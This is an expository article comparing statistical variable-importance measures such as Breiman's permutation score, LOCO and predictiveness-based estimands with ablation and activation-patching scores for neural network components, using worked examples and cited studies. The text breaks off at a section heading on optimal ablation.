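# Lessons from statistical variable importance for measuring what neural network components do

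## Background: importance scores for input variables and for network components

Variable importance is the statistical study of how much each input to a prediction contributes to its accuracy. An importance score expresses that contribution as a number. A doctor who predicts a disease from several blood measurements might use these scores to decide which measurements are worth taking. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it, now produce similar scores for the network's internal parts. They usually disable a part and record how much worse the network performs. The two kinds of score have nearly the same formula, and some of the problems statisticians have had with theirs since 2001 are relevant to the newer kind.

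### Prediction, loss and correlated covariates

A prediction function $f$ takes inputs $X = (X_1, \dots, X_p)$ and returns a guess about an outcome $Y$. Statisticians call the inputs covariates, and machine-learning researchers call them features. A loss $L(Y, f(X))$ measures how bad the guess is in one case, for instance by the squared difference between guess and outcome. The risk of the function, $\mathbb{E}[L(Y, f(X))]$, is its average loss over all the cases that could arise.

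The population is the set of all cases that could arise. Researchers have only a sample from it, which they usually split into training data, used to fit $f$, and test data, held out from fitting and used to estimate the risk. The split matters because a flexible function can fit chance patterns in its training data and so perform better on them than on new data. An importance score likewise has a population value and an estimate computed from the sample, and the two differ by chance.

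Importance scores can disagree even when the model predicts well. In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) predict the number of bicycles rented each day from 12 covariates, such as temperature, season and wind speed, using a data set of 731 observations. Their model accounts for about 90 per cent of the variation in the test data. They then compute two scores for each covariate. Marginal permutation shuffles the covariate across the days and measures the rise in error. Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) refits the model without the covariate and measures the rise in error. Temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of the records are among the top six on both scores, but in different orders. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things, and their results can differ when covariates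 carry overlapping information, as temperature and season do.

Ewald and colleagues illustrate the problem with a smaller example. Suppose that $Y$ equals $X_1$, and that $X_2$ is $X_1$ plus a little noise. $X_2$ alone predicts $Y$ almost perfectly, but it adds nothing once $X_1$ is known. Whether $X_2$ is important therefore depends on whether importance means how well a variable predicts $Y$ alone or how much it adds to the other variables. Ewald and colleagues stress that no single score can measure both.

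### From Breiman's permutation score to the present

Breiman introduced the shuffling score in 2001 in *Random Forests*, along with a predictor that takes a vote among many decision trees, each fitted to a random draw of the training cases. To see which inputs the vote depended on, he took the cases left out of each tree's draw, shuffled the values of one input among them, and ran them down the tree. After doing this for every tree, he compared the forest's error rate on the shuffled cases with its error rate on the intact ones.

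On a diabetes data set, the score ranked the second input far ahead of the others, followed by the eighth and the sixth. Breiman then fitted forests to chosen inputs only. The test error was 29.7 per cent with the second input alone and 23.1 per cent with all of them. Adding the eighth input to the second reduced the error only to 29.4 per cent, while adding the lower-ranked sixth instead reduced it to 26.4. He attributed this to the eighth input carrying some of the same information as the second. In the extreme case he described, two predictive inputs are identical. A forest picks each about equally often, so shuffling either one raises the error by the same amount, even though the second adds nothing once the first is in the model. Breiman called the approach "only a beginning".

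Much of the later work tried to define the score more precisely. In *Variable importance in trees and forests*, Ishwaran (2007) found the forest's permutation procedure too complex to analyse mathematically in detail and used a simpler definition instead, the prediction error with noise in the variable minus the error without it. In 2008, Strobl and colleagues replaced the plain shuffle with one that accounts for a variable's relation to the others. Ewald and colleagues credit Lei and colleagues with LOCO and with being among the first to base importance on hypothesis tests. They also credit Williamson and colleagues with a general framework for scores based on refitting the model.

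A separate line of work produced knockoffs, artificial variables that serve as negative controls and let a researcher limit the share of false discoveries among the variables selected. The method is about a decade old. The review *High-Dimensional Statistics* (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open problem how to generate knockoffs that leave enough power to detect real effects.

### The parts of a transformer

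A neural network computes its output in stages, and its activations are the intermediate numbers it produces for a given input. In a language model, the input is text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the output is a logit, or score, for every token that might come next. The usual design is the transformer, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes as a set of components around a shared channel, the residual stream. At each token position, the residual stream is a vector that begins as an encoding of the token. Every layer adds its output to this vector, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original encoding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Layers pass information on only through the stream, and a component in an early layer can directly affect one in a much later layer.

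Attention heads move information from one token position to another. The heads in a layer run in parallel and add their outputs independently, so a researcher can remove one without changing the others in that layer. The other main component is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time and consists of neurons. A neuron's activation is a single number. The neuron multiplies a fixed vector by this number and adds the result to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*).

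Researchers first treated neurons as the natural unit of study, but then found many that seemed to have several unrelated functions. The most famous, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores the concepts as overlapping combinations of neurons. Researchers therefore began to train a second model, the sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a network's activations as a combination of a few items from a very long learned list. Each item is called a latent, and Maleki and colleagues mention analyses with tens of millions of them.

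Several groups now doubt that researchers need autoencoder latents in place of neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found MLP neurons to be as sparse a set of units as autoencoder latents. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations on each pass through the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and its loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further and argues that the field misread its original evidence for superposition. Latents also have a weakness, which is that an autoencoder does not give a unique decomposition of the activity. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* and recommend that researchers treat the choice of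 unit as a hypothesis. Someone who scores a network has to decide what counts as a unit, whereas a statistician with a table of blood measurements rarely has to decide what counts as a column.

Researchers score groups of components as well as single ones. They can draw the network as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge from each component to every later one that takes its output as input. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) defines a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour.

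### Switching a part off

To ablate a component, a researcher runs the network with that component's value replaced and lets everything downstream compute as usual. The simple methods differ in where the replacement comes from:

- Zero ablation sets the component's value to zero.
- Mean ablation sets it to its average over a data set.
- Resample ablation uses the value the component takes on another, randomly drawn input.
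- Activation patching copies the value from a run on one chosen input into a run on another.

The names overlap in the literature. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, count resample ablation as a kind of patching. In their example, a model answers "Rome" to the prompt "The Colosseum is in". The researcher saves the model's activations on "The Louvre is in", reruns the Colosseum prompt with one layer's activations overwritten by the saved ones, and checks whether the logits shift from "Rome" towards "Paris". Both prompts are in English and state where a landmark is, so a shift points to the parts of the model that process which landmark is named. Setting the same activations to zero could disrupt how the model processes English or this type of sentence, and the researcher could not tell which. However, patching can detect only what differs between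 the two prompts.

Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zero ablation. They suggest this is because zero is an arbitrary value, and later parts of the network may rely on a component's average value as though it were a constant. Mean ablation keeps that average and removes only what varies across the chosen data set, so the choice of data set is part of the method. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, instead search for the constant that reduces the network's performance least.

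### The indirect object identification task

Many experiments on component importance use a small task that Wang and colleagues introduced. The model, GPT-2 small, reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", the indirect object of the second clause. GPT-2 small is a 2019 language model with 144 attention heads, twelve in each of its twelve layers. Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, the logit of the right name was on average 3.56 higher than that of the wrong name, and it was higher for 99.3 per cent of the prompts.

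That figure comes from comparing only two names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) counted each completion as right or wrong and measured an accuracy of 79.7 per cent on the same model. Part of the gap probably comes from prompts where a third word outranks both names, since the right name received an average probability of only 49 per cent in the original experiments.

A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads in seven classes that together carry out most of this procedure. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has already appeared. S-inhibition heads turn later attention away from "John". Name mover heads, at the last position, then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Other heads fit this procedure less well. Some push the output away from the right answer, and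 backup name movers copy the name only when a researcher has knocked out the regular name movers, a case of what is known as self-repair.

The task suits importance experiments because the answer is a single token and the prompts vary along known dimensions. It is easy to write a counterfactual input, a minimally changed prompt that removes the fact under study. Wang and colleagues computed their averages over sentences with three unrelated names, which keep the grammar of the template but no longer have one plausible answer. Heimersheim and Nanda list several other changes, each of which traces a different property. For example, swapping the roles of Mary and John reveals components that track who the indirect object is, while putting in new names reveals where the model represents the names themselves. The drawback is the small scale of a templated task on a small, old model, and Heimersheim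 and Nanda warn that patching results do not extend beyond the prompts used to obtain them.

### The analogy and its three weak points

A permutation score for covariate $j$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f(\tilde X_j, X_{-j}))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f(X))\big],$$

where $\tilde X_j$ is the shuffled covariate and $X_{-j}$ stands for all the others. Li and Janson define the importance of a component $c$ in a network $g$ by a difference of the same kind,

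$$R(g_{-c}) - R(g),$$

where $R$ is the expected loss and $g_{-c}$ is the network with the component ablated. Each is the loss with one thing replaced minus the loss with nothing replaced.

Importance scores for components resemble those for inputs partly because researchers adapted them from input scores. Li and Janson point out that researchers used zero, mean and resample ablation on input features before applying them to internal components. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that methods for scoring inputs, training examples and components all rely on the same few techniques and differ mainly in what they score. Input and component methods correspond roughly as follows.

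| Scoring a covariate | Scoring a component |
|---|---|
| Drop the covariate and refit (LOCO) | Ablate the component and keep all weights fixed |
| Shuffle the covariate across cases (marginal permutation) | Insert the component's value from a random other input (resample ablation) |
| Average the loss over test cases | Average the loss over prompts |
| Compare with the true outcome | Compare with the right answer, or with the intact network's own output |

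The analogy between variable importance and component importance is weak on one point, the researcher's access to the object of study. Ewald and colleagues argue that analysts often care less about the fitted model than about the process that generated the data, which they can study only through a finite sample. In interpretability, the object of study is the network itself, and anyone who has its weights can run it on as many inputs as they like and set any internal value by hand. This removes the uncertainty about an unseen process, but sampling uncertainty remains, because an average over a fresh sample of prompts would be somewhat different.

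Variable importance and ablation can also differ in whether the model is refit. LOCO fits a new function without the covariate, so the remaining covariates can supply whatever information they shared with it. An ablated network keeps its old weights, which Li and Janson insist on because retraining would change the model they want to explain. The permutation score does not refit either, so resample ablation is closer to Breiman's score than to LOCO. But a network can adjust within a single run without retraining, as the backup name movers do, and a fitted forest has nothing equivalent. Hu and colleagues therefore read an ablation effect as depending on both the part and how the rest of the system responds.

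The last weak point causes the most trouble for anyone who wants to borrow statistical methods unchanged. Covariates such as temperature and season are related, but neither determines the other exactly. A network's components are more tightly linked, because they all compute from the same input and later ones compute from earlier ones. Li and Janson observe that one can typically recover a neuron's value almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer. Nearly any replacement therefore gives the network a combination of internal values that no real input would produce. For covariates, statisticians avoid this problem by drawing the replacement from the covariate's distribution given all the others. But if the other components determine a component's value completely, the draw returns the original value, and the score is zero however much the network relies on that component. This is an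 inference from the definitions, and real components are only nearly determined by one another, but it shows that the standard remedy can stop measuring importance when it is applied to components.

Some statisticians have started to treat these as statistical problems. Maleki and colleagues include a section on mechanistic interpretability in their review, on the grounds that picking a circuit out of a huge number of candidate components resembles picking a few relevant variables out of thousands. They suggest measuring the "variance explained" by a circuit, by analogy with $R^2$ in regression, and using graphical models to infer which components interact. They also worry that many findings rest on small sets of examples, which invites cherry-picking, and they ask for multiple-testing methods for studies that screen thousands of neurons. Without such methods, a screen of 10,000 irrelevant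 neurons at the customary 5 per cent threshold would flag about 500 of them. The review does not carry out any of these proposals on an actual network.

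## Defining the quantity before estimating it

Before computing an importance score, a statistician decides exactly what the score should measure. That quantity is the estimand. The estimator is the procedure that turns data into a guess at the estimand, and the estimate is the number it produces.

Suppose a clinic predicts a disease from several blood measurements and wants to know how much the iron level matters. One possible estimand is the difference in the share of correct predictions, over all patients who could ever come in, between the best possible rule that uses every measurement and the best possible rule that uses every measurement except iron. A natural estimator is to fit one model with iron and one without, test both on 1,000 patients held out from the fitting, and subtract their shares of correct predictions. If the model with iron gets 870 patients right and the other gets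 840, the estimate is 0.03. Another sample of patients would give a different estimate, and another learning algorithm would make a different estimator, but the estimand would stay the same. Someone who never defined the estimand could still compute the 0.03, but couldn't say how far off it is because they would have no true value to compare it with.

### Importance as lost predictiveness

Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2021), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, give a definition of this kind that covers many measures of accuracy at once. Let $P_0$ be the true distribution of cases, and let $V(f, P_0)$ measure how well a function $f$ predicts under it, with higher values for better predictions. Write $f_0$ for the best predictor among all functions of the covariates, and $f_{0,s}$ for the best among those that ignore the covariates in a chosen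 set $s$. The importance of the set is

$$\psi_{0,s} = V(f_0, P_0) - V(f_{0,s}, P_0).$$

Nobody knows $f_0$, which is why Williamson and colleagues call it the oracle. The importance cannot be negative, because a function that ignores $s$ is still one of the candidates for $f_0$. It also does not depend on any particular learning algorithm. A researcher gets a familiar kind of score from it by choosing $V$:

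- With $V = 1 - \mathbb{E}[(Y - f(X))^2]/\mathrm{Var}(Y)$, the importance is a drop in $R^2$, the share of the outcome's variance that the prediction accounts for. The best predictor is the average outcome given the covariates.
- With $V = P(Y = f(X))$, for a yes-or-no outcome, it is a drop in accuracy. The best predictor says yes whenever the chance of yes is above one half.
- With $V$ equal to the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, it is a drop in AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve.

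These measures can disagree about the same variable. Suppose, in an example not taken from Williamson and colleagues, that half of all patients carry a marker, which is the only covariate. The disease affects 90 per cent of carriers and 60 per cent of everyone else. The best guess is "diseased" for both groups, so using the marker leaves accuracy at 75 per cent, and its importance measured by accuracy is zero. But the marker accounts for 12 per cent of the variance in disease status, and it raises the AUC from 0.5 to 0.7 if ties count as half. It would therefore help a doctor rank patients by risk, but not decide between a yes and a no for each patient.

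To estimate $\psi_{0,s}$, Williamson and colleagues fit two functions, one with the chosen covariates and one without, and put them into the formula along with the sample. For a large class of measures, this estimator needs no correction for bias in the fits, provided they improve fast enough as the sample grows, although estimators built from flexible machine-learning fits usually do need one. The correction is unnecessary here because $f_0$ maximizes $V$, so small errors in estimating $f_0$ barely change $V$. The same theory provides standard errors through influence functions.

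### Whether a variable is informative and whether a model uses it

Williamson and colleagues contrast their definition with scores such as Breiman's, which measure how much one fitted model relies on a variable. A model can barely use a variable that is valuable for prediction in the population, or rely heavily on one that is not.

Ewald and colleagues construct a case where the model uses a variable that has no information about the outcome. $X_1$ is independent of $Y$, $X_2$ is an exact copy of $X_1$, and the model predicts $X_1 - X_2$. On real data the prediction is always zero, and the mean squared error is 1, the variance of $Y$. Shuffling $X_1$ breaks the copy and raises the error to 3, so the marginal permutation score is 2, all of it from inputs that cannot occur. The population importance of $X_1$ is zero on every measure. It is debatable whether this model uses $X_1$, because the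 formula contains it but the output never varies with it on real data.

Another of their examples can illustrate the opposite case. $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent fair coins, and $Y$ is 1 when they differ and 0 otherwise. Together the coins predict $Y$ perfectly, but $X_2$ alone does no better than guessing, so the importance of $X_1$ is 0.5 on the accuracy measure. Suppose we then fit a linear regression, which Ewald and colleagues do not do. Neither coin is correlated with $Y$, so the best linear fit gives both a coefficient of zero and always predicts one half. Shuffling $X_1$ therefore changes nothing, even though the variable is as informative as it could be.

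A better model does not always fix this. Ewald and colleagues also describe an outcome whose average depends only on $X_2$, while $X_1$ sets its spread. The model with the lowest possible squared error ignores $X_1$, even though $Y$ depends on it. The $R^2$ version of Williamson and colleagues' importance is also zero for $X_1$, because it counts only improvements in predicting the average.

### Information that a network carries but does not use

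The same distinction applies when interpretability researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from a network's activations. If the probe predicts the label accurately, the activations contain information about it, but the network may produce its output without using that information.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested this with a probe for truthfulness. They asked Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to judge factual statements as true or false under an instruction to answer deceptively. They then rewrote the activations of one layer as a combination of 16,384 autoencoder latents. They ranked the latents by how closely each lined up with the probe's weights, and separately by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to small changes in each latent. The top 100 latents in the two rankings had 12 in common, well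 above the 0.6 expected by chance, but the model was not especially sensitive to most of the latents most closely aligned with the probe.

Tiwari and colleagues then removed groups of latents. Removing 16 that ranked high on both lists flipped 13 per cent of the model's answers, and removing 54 flipped 27 per cent. Removing latents that ranked high only on probe weight flipped 6 per cent and mostly changed the probe's own reading, while removing random ones flipped 1 per cent. However, the gap shrank when they ranked the latents on half of the statements and removed them on the other half. The shared latents then flipped 12.2 per cent of answers and the probe-only ones 8.5 per cent. The comparison also favoured the shared latents, because they were selected partly by how strongly they move the output. The safer conclusion is that a probe's weights are a poor guide to which latents the model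 uses.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, report mismatches in both directions within one network. They trained a vision transformer to count black shapes in an image. A vision transformer treats each patch of the image as a token and gathers its answer in an extra "classification token". In the final layers, a linear probe can read the total count from a patch that contains a shape with over 90 per cent accuracy. Yet replacing that patch's activation with the one from an image with a different count doesn't change the answer. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that by then the attention heads no longer move information from the patches to the classification token.

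In the middle layers the probe decodes the count much less accurately, but copying a shape's activation from a two-shape image into a one-shape image changes the answer from 1 to 2. Huang and Chang describe this as causal influence without accurate decoding. The copied activation must still carry some information about the count in its source image, because it moves the answer towards that count. The linear probe just decodes that information poorly. The final-layer mismatch is therefore more informative than this one. Both findings come from synthetic images and 20 image pairs.

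### Choices that fix a component's estimand

A researcher who scores a component has to choose the unit, the distribution of inputs, the replacement value, the outcome metric and the way to aggregate over inputs. Changing any of these changes the estimand. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) studied faithfulness, here the percentage of the full model's logit difference that remains after a researcher ablates everything outside a circuit. They compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found no two alike. Wang and colleagues' circuit for indirect object identification scored 87 per cent with its original method, which was mean ablation of whole heads at specific token positions. Miller and colleagues got scores above 100 per cent and below zero by ablating edges instead of heads, by resampling instead of averaging, or by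 ablating at every token position. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) still describes the replacement value, the metric and the reference distribution as choices that researchers often leave implicit.

The choice of unit affects how large a score can get. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, defend the neuron as a unit, but they judge it by what it adds to the output instead of by the inputs that activate it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the token "John" for two inputs that look unrelated, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. They also found that many neurons usually have to change before a model gets a fact wrong. If so, a study that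 ablates neurons one at a time could score nearly all of them close to zero on a fact, even though ablating them together would make the model get it wrong.

Even "neuron" can mean either a unit across all tokens or its activity at one moment, and a neuron that is dispensable on most tokens may be essential on a few. Tigges and colleagues scored activity at one moment, because they chose which activations to switch off anew on every pass. Their result also came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss in 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needs on each token falls from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number it needs grows about twentyfold. A researcher who reports the share would therefore find the largest model sparser than the smallest,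 while one who reports the number would find it less sparse.

The input distribution affects measured faithfulness even within one narrow task. Miller and colleagues found the indirect-object circuit consistently more faithful on prompts that begin with the repeated name ("When John and Mary went to the store, John ...") than on prompts that begin with the other name, so an average over both types depends on their proportions. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) accordingly treats a patching score as an average over a stated population of intervention tests.

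Miller and colleagues studied the choice of replacement value in a tiny transformer whose job is known because its weights were compiled from a program. At each position it outputs the proportion of earlier characters that are "x". The program needs one of the connections only for information about token positions, which are the same for every input. Resample ablation puts the same positions back, so the connection looks unnecessary, while zero ablation removes them, so it looks essential. Earlier researchers had treated the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer when testing three automatic search methods, all of which use or approximate resample ablation, and the methods seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit by resample ablation instead, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

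The outcome metric can compare the ablated network's output with the true answers or with the original network's output. Suppose a model predicts $X_1$ for an outcome $Y$ that is independent of $X_1$, and both have mean 0 and variance 1. The mean squared error is 2 both before and after shuffling $X_1$, so the importance of $X_1$ is zero when measured against the true outcomes. But shuffling moves the predictions by a mean squared distance of 2. A researcher should use the true outcomes to study what makes the model accurate, and the original output to study what makes it behave as it does. The choice can also reverse the sign of a score. Some heads in GPT-2 small push it away from the right name, and ablating one of them improves the logit difference. The head's importance is therefore negative when measured against the right answers, but any change it causes counts as positive when the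 metric is distance from the original output. *Position* (2026) calls on interpretability researchers to disclose the assumptions behind causal claims, including the assumption that the metric reflects the causal property of interest.

The method of aggregating over prompts can largely determine the result. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over prompts and then took the percentage. Miller and colleagues also took the percentage on each prompt and then averaged, which gave substantially higher values. To see why, suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. The ratio of the averages is 85 per cent, but the average of the ratios is 288 per cent because the second prompt has such a small denominator. On real prompts, Miller and colleagues found individual values in the tens of thousands of per cent.

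### The natural indirect effect

When the replacement value comes from a counterfactual input, the estimand has a standard form. It comes from causal mediation analysis, the study of how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Let $M(x)$ be the value that a component takes when the network reads input $x$. Let $Y(x, m)$ be the output metric when the network reads $x$ and a researcher holds the component at the value $m$. For a clean input $x$ and a counterfactual input $x'$, the natural indirect effect is

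$$\mathrm{NIE}(x, x') = Y(x, M(x)) - Y(x, M(x')).$$

The first term comes from an ordinary run. The second comes from a run on the clean input in which this one component behaves as if the input were the counterfactual. For a head in GPT-2 small, $x$ could be the prompt about Mary and John, $x'$ the same sentence with three unrelated names, and $Y$ the logit difference between the two original names. The effect is then the drop in logit difference.

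This is defined for one pair of inputs. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, write the population version as an average over a joint distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of pairs,

$$\mu = \mathbb{E}_{(x, x') \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\mathrm{NIE}(x, x')\big],$$

and the usual estimator as the mean over a finite set of pairs. (They subtract in the other order, so a helpful component gets a negative score.) They stress that the score is not a fixed property of the component. It depends on $\mathcal{D}$, which includes how the researcher makes the counterfactuals, down to the amplitude of the noise if noise is what makes them.

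The direction of the patch matters as well. In the formula above, the researcher puts a counterfactual value into a clean run, which is known as noising. Denoising puts the clean value into a counterfactual run and measures how much performance comes back:

$$\mathrm{PIE}(x, x') = Y(x', M(x)) - Y(x', M(x')).$$

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that a component's natural indirect effect (NIE) and its pure indirect effect (PIE) differ by an interaction term, $\mathrm{NIE} = \mathrm{PIE} + \mathrm{INT}$. This term measures how much the component's effect depends on what the rest of the network is processing. The names add to the confusion because Judea Pearl, who introduced the natural indirect effect in 2001, used that name for the quantity that Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the PIE.

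The interaction can account for most of a component's score. In GPT-2 small, restoring the name mover head L9H9 in a three-name prompt (denoising) raises the logit difference by 2.575 on average, the largest effect of any head. Corrupting it in a clean prompt (noising) lowers the logit difference by only 0.294, the twelfth-largest effect. Nine heads that detect the repeated name or help detect it rank in the top 26 by noising, but only one of them does by denoising, because their output helps only when other heads are also processing a prompt with a repeated name. Both rankings are valid, but a researcher who reports only one would leave out heads that belong to the circuit.

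How far the rankings diverge depends on the counterfactual. Across the heads of GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.919 between the two scores when the counterfactual swaps the two names, and 0.509 when it uses three unrelated names. With unrelated names, the correlation in GPT-2 medium was only 0.15. They prove that the interaction is at most the product of how far the change of input moves the component, how far it moves the paths around the component, and how curved the later computation is. The interaction is zero if the later computation is linear over the relevant range. Closely matched prompts therefore make the two scores agree, but they also hide heads that work mainly through interaction. With the names swapped, noising ranks all four of the circuit's induction heads outside the top 26.

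### Patching and ablation measure different quantities

Patching and ablation can disagree even when components don't interact. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves this for an idealised network that sums its components' outputs. Component $i$ outputs a number $\alpha_i(x)$ times a fixed vector, and a linear readout turns the sum into a score $s(x)$. The network decides A if $s(x)$ is positive and B if negative. Let $\beta_i$ be the effect of one unit of component $i$ on the readout, and let $x_A$ and $x_B$ be inputs for which the correct decisions are A and B, respectively.

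Patching component $i$ from $x_A$ into the run on $x_B$ changes the score by

$$\beta_i\big(\alpha_i(x_A) - \alpha_i(x_B)\big),$$

because the component's value on $x_A$ takes the place of its value on $x_B$. Ablating the component, which here means deleting its contribution, changes the score by

$$-\beta_i\,\alpha_i(x_B).$$

Patching measures the contrast between the two inputs, while ablation measures the component's absolute level on one of them, so either result can be large when the other is small.

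Khemais then constructs a case where patching any one component flips the decision but ablating any one does not. In the three-component version, each component has $\beta_i = 1$ and contributes $-\tfrac12$ on $x_B$ and $1$ on $x_A$, and the readout adds a constant $\tfrac12$. The score on $x_B$ is $-1$, so the network correctly decides B. Patching one component replaces $-\tfrac12$ with $1$, which raises the score by $\tfrac32$ to $+\tfrac12$ and flips the decision to A. Ablating one component replaces $-\tfrac12$ with $0$, which raises the score by only $\tfrac12$ to $-\tfrac12$, so the decision stays at B. A researcher who only patched would call each component sufficient to change the answer, while one who only ablated would call each dispensable. Ablating all three components raises the score to $+\tfrac12$ and flips the decision.

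Khemais attributes the disagreement to redundancy, since the remaining components still support the decision after any one ablation. The formulas also point to a simpler cause, that patching and ablation use different replacement values. Replacing the component's value on $x_B$ with any number $c$ changes the score by $\beta_i(c - \alpha_i(x_B))$. Patching sets $c$ to the value on $x_A$, and ablation sets it to zero. Mean ablation over the two inputs would set it to $\tfrac14$, which brings the score to $-\tfrac14$ and does not flip the decision either. Khemais's ablation edits the network's weights while patching edits its activations, but this difference doesn't matter. Khemais proves that, for a single component, removing the same part of its output by either route gives identical results throughout the network.

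The reverse is also possible. Suppose a component contributes $-2$ on both inputs and the score on $x_B$ is again $-1$. Patching changes nothing, because the two values are equal, but ablation raises the score to $+1$ and flips the decision. The same thing happens with the position information in Miller and colleagues' compiled transformer, because it is constant across inputs but the network depends on it.

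Real networks violate the assumption that components' contributions add up. In a transformer, an attention head's output passes through a normalisation step into the MLP of the same layer, so ablating the head also changes what the MLP contributes. Khemais measured this interaction over 39 ablations in small transformers trained on a synthetic task. The larger the interaction, the worse the idealised model predicted the ablated network, with a rank correlation of $-0.83$. The first 14 ablations showed an apparent clean threshold below which the idealised model could be trusted, which did not hold in the other 25.

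## Removing a part: leave-one-covariate-out and optimal ablation

The clinic that fitted one model with the iron measurement and one without was computing a leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) score. LOCO deletes a variable's column from the data set and refits the model without it. A component of a trained network can't be deleted this way because later parts of the network take its output as input, so a researcher has to replace that output with some value. Li and Janson's optimal ablation uses the constant with which the rest of the network performs best. This makes it the closest counterpart of LOCO for networks, although it fits only that constant instead of refitting the whole model.

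### The LOCO procedure

Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, proposed LOCO as a measure of importance that does not require the fitted model to be correct. (Later papers usually cite the 2018 journal version.) For covariate $j$ the steps are:

1. Split the cases at random into two halves.
2. Fit a prediction function $\hat\mu$ to the first half, using all the covariates.
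3. Delete covariate $j$ from the first half and run the same learning algorithm again, which gives a second function $\hat\mu_{-j}$.
4. For each case in the second half, compute the rise in absolute error, $\Delta_j = |Y - \hat\mu_{-j}(X)| - |Y - \hat\mu(X)|$.
5. Report the mean or the median of these differences.

Lei and colleagues tried the procedure on 200 simulated observations of 500 variables, only five of which affect the outcome. They used half of the observations to fit the lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero. It kept 17 variables, the five relevant ones and 12 irrelevant ones. They refitted it 17 times, leaving out a different one of these variables each time. On the other half of the data, the median rise in error was well above zero for the five relevant variables and close to zero for the other 12.

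Step 3 repeats the whole algorithm, including any variable selection. *Bootstrapping and Sample Splitting For High-Dimensional, Assumption-Free Inference* (2016) points out that the second run may therefore select quite different covariates from the first. Blesch, Watson and Wright (2022), in *Conditional Feature Importance for Mixed Data*, consider retraining a drawback because it takes a lot of computation and produces an entirely different model. They question whether the two models' errors are comparable.

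The score in step 5 compares two fitted functions, and it can be negative if the variable mostly helped the algorithm to fit noise. The population version of LOCO replaces the fitted functions with the best possible functions, with and without the variable. For squared error loss, it equals the variance of $Y$ times the importance that Williamson and colleagues define through $R^2$.

### What correlation does to the score

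A model with two covariates shows how the population score behaves. Let

$$Y = \beta_1 X_1 + \beta_2 X_2 + \varepsilon,$$

where both covariates have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is $\rho$, and the noise $\varepsilon$ is independent of them. Suppose also that the average of $X_1$ given $X_2$ is $\rho X_2$, as it is for jointly normal variables. The best predictor with both covariates is $\beta_1 X_1 + \beta_2 X_2$, and its expected squared error is the variance of the noise.

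Without $X_1$, the best predictor puts $\rho X_2$ in its place and becomes $(\beta_2 + \rho\beta_1) X_2$. Its error is $\beta_1(X_1 - \rho X_2) + \varepsilon$. The variance of $X_1 - \rho X_2$ is $1 - 2\rho^2 + \rho^2 = 1 - \rho^2$, so the expected squared error rises by

$$\psi_{\text{LOCO}} = \beta_1^2\,(1 - \rho^2).$$

With $\beta_1 = 1$, the importance of $X_1$ is 1 when the covariates are uncorrelated, 0.19 when their correlation is 0.9, and 0.02 when it is 0.99. The importance falls, even though the coefficient stays the same, because $X_1$ contains less information that $X_2$ lacks.

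Verdinelli and Wasserman generalize this result for linear models in *Feature Importance* (2023), where a variable's LOCO score is its squared coefficient times the part of its variance that the other covariates can't predict. They accept that a score of zero for a perfectly correlated variable is "technically correct", since dropping the variable doesn't make the predictions worse. But they expect users to conclude wrongly that the prediction does not depend on it. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021), also by Verdinelli and Wasserman, proposes a version of LOCO that is unaffected by the correlation.

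### The best constant

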